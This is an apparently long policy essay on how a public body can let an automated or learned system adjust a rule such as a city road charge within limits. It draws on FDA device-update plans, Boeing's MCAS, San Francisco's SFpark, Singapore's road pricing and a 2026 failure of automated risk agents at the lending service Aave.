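Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans in 28 (16.7%) of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, and more than half of those 28 were in radiology. These figures show how many manufacturers wanted the flexibility, but not whether the plans prevent bad updates.

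*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. An updated version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update performed no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The city could set similar conditions for a new traffic model.

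This approach is less settled when a language model does the testing. According to the preprint *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that judge another system's output. A 2026 FDA discussion paper raises the question of how to evaluate such a judge but does not specify what evidence is needed for a change the judge selected. The preprint proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such change, though it acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether its proposals are feasible.

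### The White House's dollar figure

US agencies must send "significant" rules to the White House's regulatory office for review before publishing them. Under Executive Order 12866, from 1993, a rule is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored it to $100 million in January 2025. Inflation has cut the real value of $100 million by more than half since 1993, so rules with smaller real effects now count as significant.

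A rule with an economic effect below $100 million can still be significant. It qualifies if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, competition, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments. It also qualifies if it seriously conflicts with another agency's action, or if it materially alters the budgetary impact of benefits, grants, user fees or loans, or the rights of the people who receive them. Finally, it qualifies if it raises novel legal or policy issues. The order's criteria therefore cover who gains and loses and policy disputes as well as the size of the effect, but none concerns reversibility.

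### Who classifies the change

In all three regimes, whoever wants to make the change classifies it first. A nuclear operator decides whether its change meets any of the eight criteria. It must keep a written evaluation explaining its decision and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC might therefore not learn of a mistake for two years, and the road-charge system could make eight adjustments in that time. A device manufacturer likewise decides whether an update fits its plan. US agencies tell the White House which planned rules they consider significant, and its regulatory office has ten working days to disagree.

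Agencies and vendors can save time and money by classifying a change as minor. An agency could split a rule that costs $150 million a year into two that cost $75 million each, so that both fall below the threshold for a major rule, or a vendor could describe a new model as maintenance. To prevent splitting, a city could require staff to classify changes as a group if they serve the same purpose or are planned at the same time. Relabelling is harder to catch because the reviewer often depends on the applicant's description of the change.

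The Boeing 737 MAX shows how serious this can be. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could now set it off repeatedly, which happened on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

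The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had described MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a modification of an existing system and said it would rarely activate. Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they did not. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

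In 2020, a House of Representatives committee described Boeing's incentive to avoid calling MCAS a new function. Minutes from 2013 showed Boeing employees worrying that the label might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on training. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud in 2022.

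Boeing's first description of MCAS fitted the 0.6-degree version much better than the one that went into service. An approval should therefore apply only to the version the approver examined, and any later change to what the software can do should require a new classification. The city should also make sure the person who decides on such a change hears about it, because only some of the FAA's staff learned of the change to MCAS. The vendor should not have the final say on whether its own update is minor, because it would gain from a quick release.

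### Six changes to the road charge

Suppose that traffic in the city centre averaged 18 km/h last quarter and that six proposals are now on the table.

A 4% rise in the charge, from $4.00 to $4.16, is minor because it is within the step limit, costs a daily driver $40 a year, and is easy to refund. The council has also already decided that the charge should go up when traffic is slower than 20 km/h.

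Starting the charge 15 minutes earlier, at 6:45 instead of 7:00, is a major change. It lengthens a twelve-hour charging day by about 2%, but people who arrive in that time would go from paying nothing to paying $4.00. Some of them are probably nurses and cleaners on early shifts who can't choose when to start work. The council could let the system adjust the start time within a fixed range, but only after finding out who travels at those hours.

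Removing the small disability exemption is also a major change, even if it would have no measurable effect on traffic. Each of the 300 exempt drivers could lose $1,000 a year, and whether they should pay is a question of values. This change should never count as minor under the mandate, however good the system's record.

Adding one street to the charging zone is a major change if the street is beside a hospital. Even if the zone has several hundred streets, patients and visitors would have to pay to reach the hospital, and some patients might put off treatment. Removing the street from the zone would also be a major change, since drivers avoiding the charge could then crowd the road that ambulances use.

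Replacing a speed sensor is a major change unless the council has approved a specification and a test for replacements. If the new sensor reads 2 km/h too low, the system will record traffic moving at 21 km/h as 19 and raise the charge, although nothing has changed on the road. The city can catch this error by running the old and new sensors side by side for a month. If the new one meets the specification and the readings match, the replacement can count as minor. Switching from roadside sensors to location data from phones is major even if the averages match, because the data would come from a different group of drivers.

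A new version of the vendor's model changes the rule if it sets a different charge for the same speeds. Almost any new version will do that somewhere, so new versions are major by default, and the council may prefer to approve a plan like the FDA's. The plan would state which parts of the model the vendor may change, how far the new charges may differ from the old ones, and which past quarters of data the city will withhold from the vendor for testing. An update that met those terms would be minor, but a switch to a different kind of model would go back to the council. The 5% cap is not enough by itself, because two versions could set charges of $3.80 and $4.20 for the same traffic.

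## Setting the target, the adjustment rule and its limits

Once the council has decided that the system may change the road charge, the mandate has to spell out how. The usual design is a loop:

1. Measure the traffic over a fixed period, such as a quarter.
2. Compare the measurement with the target.
3. Compute a change to the charge.
4. Clip the change, which means cutting it back to the nearest value that the limits allow.
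5. Publish the new charge, together with the measurement behind it.
6. Wait until the cooldown ends, then start again.

In the hypothetical city, the target of 20 to 30 km/h is also a *no-change band*, a range of measurements for which the charge stays the same. If the council had chosen a single target of 25 km/h, the system would change the charge nearly every quarter, because traffic rarely averages exactly 25.

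The city already has a step limit and a cooldown. Suppose the council adds a *floor* of $2.00 and a *ceiling* of $6.00, the lowest and highest values the charge may take. The clipping step is then:

```
new charge = min(C, max(F, p + min(S, max(−S, d))))
```

Here p is the current charge, d is the change that the adjustment rule proposes, S is the step limit, F is the floor and C is the ceiling. If the charge is $4.00 and a learned model proposes adding 35 cents, the 5% step limit cuts the increase to 20 cents, and the new charge is $4.20. If the charge is $5.90, a 5% increase would raise it to almost $6.20, so the ceiling limits it to $6.00.

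The step limit and the cooldown together determine how fast the charge can move. At 5% a quarter, the charge needs nine increases, or a little over two years, to rise from $4.00 to the ceiling. Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service discussed later, also combines a step limit with a cooldown. The floor and ceiling stay fixed even if the council approves a new charge, whereas a cumulative limit is measured from the last value that people approved.

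The cooldown also has to be long enough for drivers to react. If they need six months to rearrange their journeys, traffic will still be slow one quarter after an increase, and the system will raise the charge again. Once drivers have adjusted to both increases, the charge will be higher than necessary.

### San Francisco's parking meters

San Francisco began running a loop like this on its parking meters in August 2011. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) wanted drivers to find a free space on every block most of the time, so it set a target of 60–80% occupancy, the share of spaces in use. In the pilot project, called SFpark, a sensor in the ground at each space recorded whether a car was parked there. About every eight weeks the agency applied the following rule, which comes from SFMTA's *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation Summary* (2014):

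| Average occupancy | Change in the hourly price |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | +$0.25 |
| 60–80% | none |
| 30–60% | −$0.25 |
| below 30% | −$0.50 |

Each block had its own prices, which could differ between morning, midday and late afternoon, and between weekdays and weekends. The floor was $0.25 an hour and the ceiling $6.00. SFMTA made ten adjustments in the two years to June 2013. Raising a block's price from $3.50 to $6.00 would have taken all ten.

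The formula calculated the prices, but the Director of Transportation has the legal power to set them, according to SFMTA's *On-Street Parking Pricing Policies*. A separate section of the city's transportation code sets the minimum and maximum prices, so the Director can't change those limits.

SFMTA compared seven pilot areas, which had about 6,000 metered spaces, with two control areas where it left parking management alone:

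| Measure | Pilot areas | Control areas |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 60–80% occupancy | +31% | +6% |
| Time at 90–100% occupancy | −16% | +51% |
| Drivers' reported time to find a space | −43% | −13% |
| Vehicle miles travelled per day | −30% | −6% |
| Double parking | −22% | −5% |

The average meter price in the pilot areas fell from $2.69 to $2.58 an hour, so SFMTA did not get these results by raising meter prices overall.

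But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the formula. The pilot areas also got longer time limits and meters that were easier to pay. Drivers there initially searched for an average of 11 minutes 36 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 24 seconds in the control areas, so search times had more room to fall. The city was also coming out of a recession, and SFMTA acknowledges that it had no good match for the downtown pilot area.

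Starting to charge for parking, a decision made without a formula, had a much larger effect than the 25-cent adjustments. On blocks where SFMTA installed meters for the first time in 2011, the share of time when parking was too full fell from 90% to 15%. Starting to charge on a street is a major change by the tests given earlier.

SFMTA made the pilot permanent in July 2014, and its board adopted demand-based pricing for the whole city in December 2017. The agency now adjusts prices about once a quarter and no longer makes 50-cent cuts. It estimates occupancy from meter payments, according to its *Citywide Meter Rate Adjustments*, and publishes spreadsheets of every adjustment on every block. Payment records miss cars whose drivers don't pay, so the estimate has to correct for those cars or full streets will look emptier than they are.

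In April 2025 the board raised every meter price in the city by 25 cents and lifted the floor from $0.50 to $1.00. ABC7 News' *SF approves parking meter rate hike* linked the increase to a projected $320 million deficit. The increase equaled one step of the formula, but the board applied it to full and empty blocks alike to raise money. Because of the higher floor, the formula can no longer reduce the price below $1.00 on a street that stays empty.

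The ceiling now rises by $1 a year and should have reached $14 in July 2026. Under the same amendment (SFMTA, 2025), the Director may adjust a meter's price at most once every 28 days. The older code of the City and County of San Francisco provided that rates "will be increased" on a block at 80% occupancy or above. The amended code provides that the Director "may use" the formula, which appears to make it optional. If so, a driver can still check whether a price follows the formula but has weaker grounds for complaint if it doesn't.

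### The dispute over SFpark's first year

In the Fillmore district, every block started at $2.00 an hour. On blocks where the morning price rose over the pilot, it reached an average of $3.63, and occupancy fell from 86% to 70%. But occupancy also fell from 76% to 66% on the few blocks where the morning price ended at $2.00, according to SFMTA's *SFpark Pilot Project Evaluation* (2014). Some of the improvement on the more expensive blocks might have happened without the price increases.

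Economists measure the response to a price by its *elasticity*, here the percentage change in occupancy divided by the percentage change in price. Pierce and Shoup (2013), in *Getting the Prices Right*, calculated it for 5,294 price changes in SFpark's first year. The average was −0.4, so a 10% price rise went with a 4% fall in occupancy. After price changes on the emptiest and fullest blocks, occupancy moved in the intended direction about two thirds of the time.

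Individual blocks varied widely. On one block of Van Ness Avenue, the morning price fell from $3.00 to $2.75 and occupancy rose from 33% to 47%. The price then fell to $2.50, and occupancy dropped to 20%. Pierce and Shoup concluded that planners would never be able to predict the right price for every block, and that trial and error was the better method.

Millard-Ball, Weinberger and Hampshire (2014) replied in *Evaluating the Impacts of Performance-Based Parking* that SFpark's formula can produce such an elasticity even if drivers ignore prices. A block that is usually 75% full may sometimes rise above 80% by chance, perhaps because a nearby restaurant is busy, and the formula then raises the price. In the next period, occupancy will probably return to about 75% with or without the price rise. In the records, this reversion to the mean looks the same as drivers responding to the price.

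To see how much this could matter, they simulated each block's occupancy as random variation around its own average and applied SFMTA's rule to it. Although prices had no effect on the simulated drivers, the average elasticity over 10,000 simulations was −0.56, stronger than the −0.4 that Pierce and Shoup had found in the real data.

Millard-Ball and colleagues also compared real blocks on either side of each threshold. A block at 79% occupancy kept its price, while the price rose by 25 cents on an otherwise similar block at 80%. If drivers had responded to the increase, occupancy should have dropped on the second block compared with the first. In more than two years of data, they found no such drop at 80%, and no sign of a response at the 30% or 60% thresholds.

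I find their objection convincing as far as single price changes go, but it doesn't show that SFpark failed.

 

In a separate study, the same researchers did find measurable changes in occupancy and in cruising for spaces, though not until the second year. Drivers may ignore a difference of 25 cents but notice when one street costs $3.63 and the next $1.00. Millard-Ball and colleagues advise cities either to make changes large enough to notice or to commit to the scheme for longer. In general, limiting adjustments to very small steps protects drivers from sudden increases but makes it hard to tell whether a change did any good.

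### How measurement error causes needless changes

Measurement errors can also trigger price changes. Suppose a block's true occupancy is 70%, in the middle of the 60–80% band, and the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 8 points. A reading falls outside the band only if it is off by more than 10 points, or 1.25 standard deviations. The formula would therefore change a correct price in about 21% of reviews.

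If better sensors cut the standard deviation to 4 points, a reading has to be wrong by 2.5 standard deviations to cause a needless change, which happens in about 1% of reviews. In a city with 1,000 such blocks, needless changes per review would fall from about 210 to 12.

The gain is much smaller near the edge of the band. A block that is truly 78% full gets a needless increase in about 40% of reviews when the standard deviation is 8 points, and still in 31% when it is 4. Errors can also prevent a needed increase. With the 8-point standard deviation, a block that is truly 85% full reads below 80%, and so misses its increase, in about 27% of reviews.

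A city that can't afford better sensors has other options, each with a cost:

- It can average more readings, but halving the error takes about four times as many independent ones.
- It can widen the band to 55–85%, which cuts needless changes at 70% occupancy from 21% to about 6%. A block that is 84% full would then usually keep its price.
- It can require two readings in a row on the same side of the band. Only about 2% of pairs would then trigger a needless change, but a crowded block would wait another eight weeks for its first increase.

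None of these helps if a sensor always errs in the same direction, so the city also has to check its sensors against manual counts.

### Singapore's road charges

Since 1998, Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) has run Electronic Road Pricing, which charges drivers as they pass certain points on busy roads. The LTA reviews the charges every quarter, as acting transport minister Siow (2026) confirmed to Parliament in *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates*. The target is 45 to 65 km/h on expressways and 20 to 30 km/h on other main roads, the same range as in the hypothetical city. The LTA raises charges when speeds are consistently below the range and lowers them when speeds are consistently above it. In 2017, the speed data for expressways came from traffic cameras and taxis with GPS, according to Khaw's *Measurement of Speed of Vehicles in Assessing ERP Charges for Expressway*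 (2017).

Singapore usually changes its charges in steps of S$1 (about US$0.78). The step was S$0.50 until 2008, when the LTA doubled it because drivers had become less sensitive to the charges. Raising a charge from S$3 to S$4 is a 33% increase, far more than the hypothetical city's 5%, so Singapore has accepted larger jumps in price so that drivers notice the changes.

In the same reform, the LTA kept the lower speed thresholds of 45 and 20 km/h but made the rule stricter by changing how it measured speed. Instead of using the average speed, the new method required speeds to be above the threshold at least 85% of the time, according to LTA's *Measures To Manage Road Usage* (2008). A road that averaged 48 km/h but fell below 45 for a third of the time would have passed before but would now fail. The LTA found six more locations below the range under the new method and planned charges there.

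The LTA raised charges by S$1 at four locations in January 2026, and again at four locations from 23 March, according to LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026). Charges rose at two locations on 29 June. After its November review, the LTA announced two more increases for 4 January 2027, one from S$4 to S$5, according to The Straits Times' *ERP rates at PIE, CTE stretches to rise by $1* (2026).

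The LTA also lowers charges in advance when it expects less traffic. It cut them by S$1 at six locations during the June school holidays and at 12 locations from 23 November to 31 December. San Francisco's formula could respond to a quiet month only after the month had ended, and Pierce and Shoup recommended that the city add seasonal adjustments.

The LTA took much longer to bring back the charge around Orchard Road, a shopping district, than to make the other increases. Driving there had been free of the charge since April 2020, and traffic had been persistently too slow since October 2025. In March 2026 the LTA said it was watching the area. In May it warned that it would bring back the charge if congestion got worse, according to LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* (2026). A S$1 charge on weekdays from 11:00 to 19:00 took effect on 7 September, under LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from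 7 September 2026* (2026). In November the LTA was still considering whether to charge on Saturdays too, according to CNA's *ERP rates to rise at two locations from Jan 4* (2026).

A fixed formula would probably have restored the charge after the first slow quarter. The longer wait made a false alarm very unlikely, but it meant several more months of slow traffic. It also gave notice to people who had paid nothing for six years. The step was S$1, as elsewhere, but the LTA was more cautious about starting a charge than about raising one.

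### Replacing the formula with a learned model

SFpark's formula adjusts prices based on the last period's occupancy, whereas a learned model has to predict how drivers will respond to a new price. The dispute over SFpark shows why ordinary records are a poor basis for that prediction. A model trained on the first year's data might estimate that a 10% price rise cuts occupancy by 4%, when much of that apparent effect came from blocks returning to their usual occupancy. Prices chosen using that estimate might not produce the predicted response.

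The most reliable remedy is to experiment by changing the charge for reasons unrelated to traffic. The road-charge city could toss a coin each quarter to choose between $3.90 and $4.10. But this is an experiment on the public. If 60,000 drivers each pay an extra 10 cents a day for a quarter, it costs them about $375,000 in total. The council should decide whether that is acceptable, and the mandate should state how far and how often the system may vary the charge for experiments.

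The step limit also restricts what the model can learn. If drivers reacted to the road charge as strongly as Pierce and Shoup thought they did to parking prices, a 5% increase would reduce traffic by only 2%, and bad weather or a closed street could easily hide that change. A single charge that changes once a quarter yields 40 observations in ten years, whereas SFpark produced over 5,000 price changes in one year. A learned model is therefore better suited to a scheme with many separate prices than to one citywide charge, and the fixed formula is the better starting point for the hypothetical city.

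Another difficulty is that the target is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the public body wants. SFMTA wanted drivers to be able to find a space, but it measured average occupancy. Most meters stopped charging at 6 p.m., so a driver could arrive at 5 p.m., pay for one hour and stay all night. Pierce and Shoup point out that a block could therefore be too empty at 4 p.m. and too full at 5 p.m. Occupancy of 50%, 70% and 90% in three successive hours would still average 70%, which is on target.

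The fixed formula would not change the price on such a block. A learned model could make the problem worse, because it searches for the prices that score best, and an uneven afternoon scores as well as a steady one. In the road-charge city, a model that could set a different charge at each entry point might raise the average speed by pushing cars onto residential streets that have no sensors. The city can catch this by measuring things the model isn't trying to improve. SFMTA, for example, recorded search times, double parking and bus speeds alongside occupancy.

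People also adapt to a rule once it is in force. California lets drivers with a disabled parking placard park at meters free and without a time limit, so higher prices increase the temptation to misuse one. SFpark's staff told Pierce and Shoup that this was widespread. When the price on a full block rises, paying drivers may leave and placard holders may take their spaces. Occupancy then stays above 80% and the formula raises the price again, which can continue until the price reaches the ceiling.

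Results were better where most drivers paid. On blocks where drivers had paid for at least 85% of the occupied time, the time when parking was too full fell by 45%, compared with 16% across all the pilot areas. In 1995, Michigan changed its law so that only people with severe disabilities could park free, a change that neither a formula nor a learned model could have made by adjusting prices. The state had issued 500,000 disability placards before the reform, and only 10,000 people applied for the new kind.

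Adaptation is harder to follow when the rule is also being updated. Drivers change their habits in response to the model's charges, engineers retrain the model on the new habits, and the charges change again. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a simulated economy, where software agents gathered materials, traded and built houses while a planner set their income taxes. The agents and the planner both learned by trial and error. The planner struck a better balance between equality and output than the tax systems it was compared with, even though some agents learned to shift income between tax periods to pay less. A city could use a simulation like this to look for loopholes before it charges anyone, but real drivers may find loopholes that the simulated ones missed.

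## Testing the system and planning for its failure

Limits on a system can cause harm if nobody has tested how they work together. This happened in March 2026 at Aave, a private cryptocurrency lending service that let automated agents change its settings within limits set by vote.

People deposit cryptocurrency with Aave to earn interest, and others borrow it. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, hold the assets and enforce the terms. Owners of Aave's token vote on how the service runs.

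A borrower has to post *collateral*, assets worth more than the loan. Suppose the debt may not exceed 95% of the collateral's value. A borrower with $100,000 of collateral can safely owe $93,000. If the collateral loses 2.85% of its value, the limit drops to about $92,300, and anyone may *liquidate* the loan by repaying debt for the borrower and taking collateral worth slightly more in return. Automated traders look for such loans and can liquidate them within seconds.

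### Who could change Aave's settings

Token holders voted on the step limits and cooldowns. Human *risk stewards* could change settings within those rules without another vote. Chaos Labs, the firm that managed Aave's risks, chose the changes, and the software firm BGD Labs checked them.

This took a lot of work. To raise a cap on deposits or borrowing, staff had to spot the need, run a simulation, publish a report, prepare the transaction and get BGD Labs' approval. They had made 178 cap changes since October 2024 when the firm proposed automating them, in Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation* (2025). (ARFC is Aave's label for a proposal that is open for comment, and "risk oracle" is the firm's name for the software that recommends new values.)

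Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes how the agents worked. Chaos Labs' software calculated a new value outside the blockchain. A smart contract then checked the size and timing of the change before applying it. Each agent was allowed to change only the settings it needed for its task.

The stewards' limits in this table come from BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, and the agents' limits from later proposals and reports:

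| Setting | Human risk stewards | Automated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on total deposits and borrowing | 100% every 3 days | 30% every 3 days |
| Extra interest when deposits run short | 5 percentage points every 3 days | 4 percentage points every 8 hours |
| Price cap on certain tokens | 5% every 3 days | 3% every 3 days |

The agents' steps were smaller, but the agent for extra interest could act nine times as often as the stewards. The stewards could change the point at which a loan can be liquidated by no more than 0.25 percentage points every three days.

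### The update of 10 March 2026

The agent that failed managed the price cap on wstETH. This token represents ether, a cryptocurrency, that its owner has locked up to earn rewards. As the rewards build up, one wstETH is worth more and more units of a related token, stETH. An attacker who pushed this exchange rate up artificially could borrow more than the collateral was really worth, so Aave limits the rate it will accept:

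```
cap = reference rate + allowed growth per second × seconds since the reference date
```

If nobody updates the reference rate and date, the cap becomes too loose, because it allows the rate to grow faster than it really does. By mid-2025 the wstETH rate could have jumped by up to 9% before reaching the cap, according to Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025). Chaos Labs proposed the agent to keep both values current. Token holders backed the idea in July 2025, and the vote that authorised the agent took effect on the morning of 10 March 2026.

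The agent made its first update about two hours later. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains what went wrong:

1. The stored reference rate was 1.1572. The agent's software correctly calculated that the rate seven days earlier had been about 1.2282.
2. Moving to 1.2282 required a 6.1% increase, but the contract allowed at most 3% every three days. The new reference rate was therefore only 1.1919.
3. The reference date had no matching limit, so it moved all the way to seven days earlier.
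4. The contract now treated 1.1919 as the rate of a week ago. It added a week's growth and arrived at a cap of about 1.1939.
5. The real rate was about 1.23. Aave used the lower cap instead and so valued wstETH 2.85% too low.

Automated traders carried out 47 liquidations in about two minutes, according to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a report by a second risk firm working for Aave. They repaid about $26.6 million of debt on 34 accounts. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' loss at about $1.03 million. About $761,000 of this was extra collateral that the traders received because of the low price, and $267,000 was the bonus Aave pays for liquidations. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) described the loss as $26 million, but that was the volume of loans liquidated.

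Chaos Labs paused further updates at 13:13 UTC, almost an hour and a half after the liquidations. The stewards restored the correct price at 15:53, a little over four hours after the faulty update.

### How a protective limit contributed

Without the 3% limit, the agent would have stored the right rate with the right date, and the cap would have stayed above the real rate. The contract could also have rejected the update outright without harm, because the old cap was too loose to affect borrowers. The harm occurred because the limit held back the reference rate but not its date, and the two only made sense together.

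The 5% limit with a 14-day cooldown that token holders had backed in July 2025 would not have prevented this either. It would have allowed a reference rate of only about 1.215, so Aave would still have undervalued wstETH by about 1%.

The price error was also smaller than the 3% step limit, so the size of the change gave no warning. For a loan with a 95% debt limit, undervaluing the collateral by 2.85% has the same effect as lowering that limit by about 2.7 percentage points. The human stewards could lower the debt limit by only 0.25 points at a time, so the price-cap agent could indirectly make a much larger change than they were allowed to make in one step.

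The road-charge city could make the same mistake. Suppose residents get a $1.00 discount on the $4.00 charge, and the system proposes cutting the charge to $3.40 and the discount to 40 cents, so that residents still pay $3.00. The 5% step limit allows the charge to fall only to $3.80, but if the discount has no limit, it still falls to 40 cents. Residents would then pay $3.40, a 13% increase that neither the council nor the system's designers intended. If settings depend on each other, the mandate should require the system to change them together or not at all.

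### The operator's account and its critics

Chaos Labs first blamed conflicting constraints in the smart contracts and said that the incident did not reflect a flaw in the design of the price cap or of its own software. In a later reply, it accepted responsibility as the operator and called the failure a narrow edge case that arose because nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year. The rate normally changes by less than 0.1% a week, so the 3% limit would not have mattered under regular updates.

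LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) answered that the limit was a known, fixed property of the contract and that the agent's software should have produced updates within it. It called the failure "deterministic and reproducible", meaning that the same inputs would produce it every time and a simulation would have caught it.

LlamaRisk's explanation is more convincing. Chaos Labs had proposed the agent because reference rates became outdated, so an outdated rate was the most predictable starting point for its first update.

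LlamaRisk also complained that it had no access to Chaos Labs' code. It didn't need the code to find this problem, because the formula, the stored rate and the 3% limit were all public. LlamaRisk had reviewed and supported the proposal in July 2025 without pointing out the mismatch. It had something to gain from the criticism, since it was asking for the power to co-sign updates.

Access to the code matters more in an earlier dispute about the agent that adjusts extra interest. When borrowers have taken nearly all the deposits of a token, depositors may be unable to withdraw, so Aave charges more interest to encourage repayment. When borrowing passed 92% of deposits, the agent was supposed to raise a setting that controls this extra interest. The published minimum for the setting was 8%. On 6 February 2026, borrowing reached 95%, but the setting fell to 6.5%. It later stayed below 8% for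 125 hours, according to LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026).

Chaos Labs replied in the same thread that 8% was a starting value, not an enforced floor. It said it had lowered the setting deliberately because a sudden rise in interest could have pushed many borrowers to sell at once. That may have been sensible, but LlamaRisk quotes the original proposal as promising credible floors and mechanical limits, and outsiders could not see which values the software was using. The contract did not block the cut because it was well within the agent's step limit of 4 percentage points, and a step limit doesn't check whether a system is following its published rule.

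### Who paid, and who took over

Several firms contributed to the failed update, and Aave's own treasury was to compensate the borrowers. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026), a proposal by another firm working for Aave, set aside about 513 ether for them. Aave had already recovered about 155 ether, and later recoveries reduced the net cost to about 317 ether. One participant supported the refunds but demanded that the firm responsible repay the treasury, since otherwise the firm would have little financial reason to test more carefully. TokenLogic's proposal did not require this.

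Chaos Labs withdrew from Aave in early April, saying the arrangement no longer reflected how it believed risk should be managed. It left even though Aave Labs, which develops the service, had supported raising its budget to $5 million. Aave Labs disputed parts of Chaos Labs' account. BGD Labs had left a few days earlier.

The agents published no updates after 8 April, according to LlamaRisk. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over as risk stewards, and both had to sign each change. They now had to make by hand the kinds of changes the agents had been making, which was a much bigger job than it had been before automation. One type of agent alone had made 179 updates in February, according to *February 2026* (2026), a monthly report on Aave's forum.

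LlamaRisk has since proposed automating some of this work again. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* says that manual operation takes a lot of staff time and depends on a few key people. Under the plan, Aave would own all the contracts and the agent's settings would be public.

### Testing before launch

The easiest test is to replay past data through the system and see what it would have done. LlamaRisk did this for its new proposal, which covers tokens that, like bonds, have a fixed value on a set date. It ran the pricing rule over the full history of 16 markets and varied how far Aave's price could drift from the market price before the rule corrected it. With a threshold of 0.05%, Aave's price was too high 49% of the time, but typically by less than 0.02%. With a threshold of 0.5%, it was too high 29% of the time, but typically by about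 0.1%. Aave's voters can use these results to choose between more frequent corrections and larger errors.

The road-charge city could replay several years of speed data in the same way. The replay would show which charges the system would have set, but not how drivers would have responded. The city should also add faults to the data, such as a sensor stuck at zero, a missing quarter or a charge that nobody has updated for a year. Chaos Labs had tested its price-cap method on historical wstETH data, but acknowledged after the incident that its usual scenarios did not cover such an old starting value.

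Next, the system should go through a trial in which it receives live data and calculates each charge while staff continue to set the real one. The trial has to include the limits and the software that applies them. The agent's target of 1.2282 was correct, so checking only the target would have revealed nothing wrong. A quarterly system produces only four charges a year, so the city could have it calculate a trial charge every week.

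LlamaRisk recommends asking, before approving an agent, what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits allow. In the city, a wrong increase to $4.20 would cost 60,000 drivers an extra 20 cents each working day, or about $750,000 in total over a quarter. The council can then decide whether 5% is an acceptable limit and how much to keep for refunds. It should also test the most extreme combinations of changes, because the residents' discount in the earlier example causes trouble only when the charge changes with it.

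Someone other than the operator should be able to run these tests. The city's contract with a vendor should give an independent reviewer the code, the current settings and the ability to run the system on data the reviewer chooses. LlamaRisk suggested a private review of test suites as a compromise for vendors that want to protect trade secrets. That would help the council, but the public would still have to trust the reviewer. Aave's plan for a public register of settings would let anyone check whether the current settings match the approved ones.

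A staged release limits the damage from mistakes that testing misses. Aave's agent for deposit and borrowing caps started with 15 markets on one of the blockchains where Aave operates. Chaos Labs later kept markets below $5 million under manual control because small markets are more volatile, according to Chaos Labs' *[ARFC-Addendum]: Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification*. The city has only one charge, so it can't start with a few streets, but it could use a 1% step limit for the first year. It would learn little about how drivers respond from changes of 4 cents, but it could check whether the measurements, limits and billing work together.

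### Checking each change

Testing before launch can't cover every situation, so the system should also simulate each change before it takes effect. On 10 March, this would have required only comparing the new cap with the current exchange rate. Chaos Labs planned to add such a check and to adjust the reference date whenever a limit held back the reference rate.

The city's check could calculate the new bill for each group of drivers, including residents and delivery firms, and stop the change if any bill rose by more than 5%. This would have caught the 13% increase for residents. If a change fails the check, the old charge should stay in force and the system should alert a named member of staff. Staff should not be able to switch the check off just because it often stops changes.

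### Reversing a change and taking over

At Aave, even a quick human response would have been too late, because the liquidations took only two minutes. One forum member suggested an automatic *circuit breaker*, which would pause liquidations after an unusual fall in price. Chaos Labs objected that the price cap sometimes has to go below the reported rate, because an attacker may have inflated that rate. A circuit breaker could interfere with this protection. The objection is a good reason to be careful about automatic pauses, but it matters less for a check on routine updates, because the check can leave the previous cap in place.

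For the road charge, the mandate could require the system to return to the last charge that passed all its checks if sensors fail or a manual count contradicts them. Suspending the charge would be riskier, since traffic could increase sharply. The mandate should also specify who can switch the system off and who can restart it. Billing records should identify everyone who paid too much, because restoring the old charge doesn't return their money.

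Staff must also be able to run the scheme without the system. Aave had kept its manual stewards as a fallback, and LlamaRisk already had its own methods and monitoring when Chaos Labs left. A city whose only expert works for the vendor would have more trouble. Once a year, its staff could calculate and publish the quarterly charge themselves, using the city's own copy of the data. The vendor's contract should require several months' notice and a handover. A city with hundreds of separate charges should also decide beforehand which ones staff would update first and which could stay unchanged for a while.

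### What does not carry over to a public body

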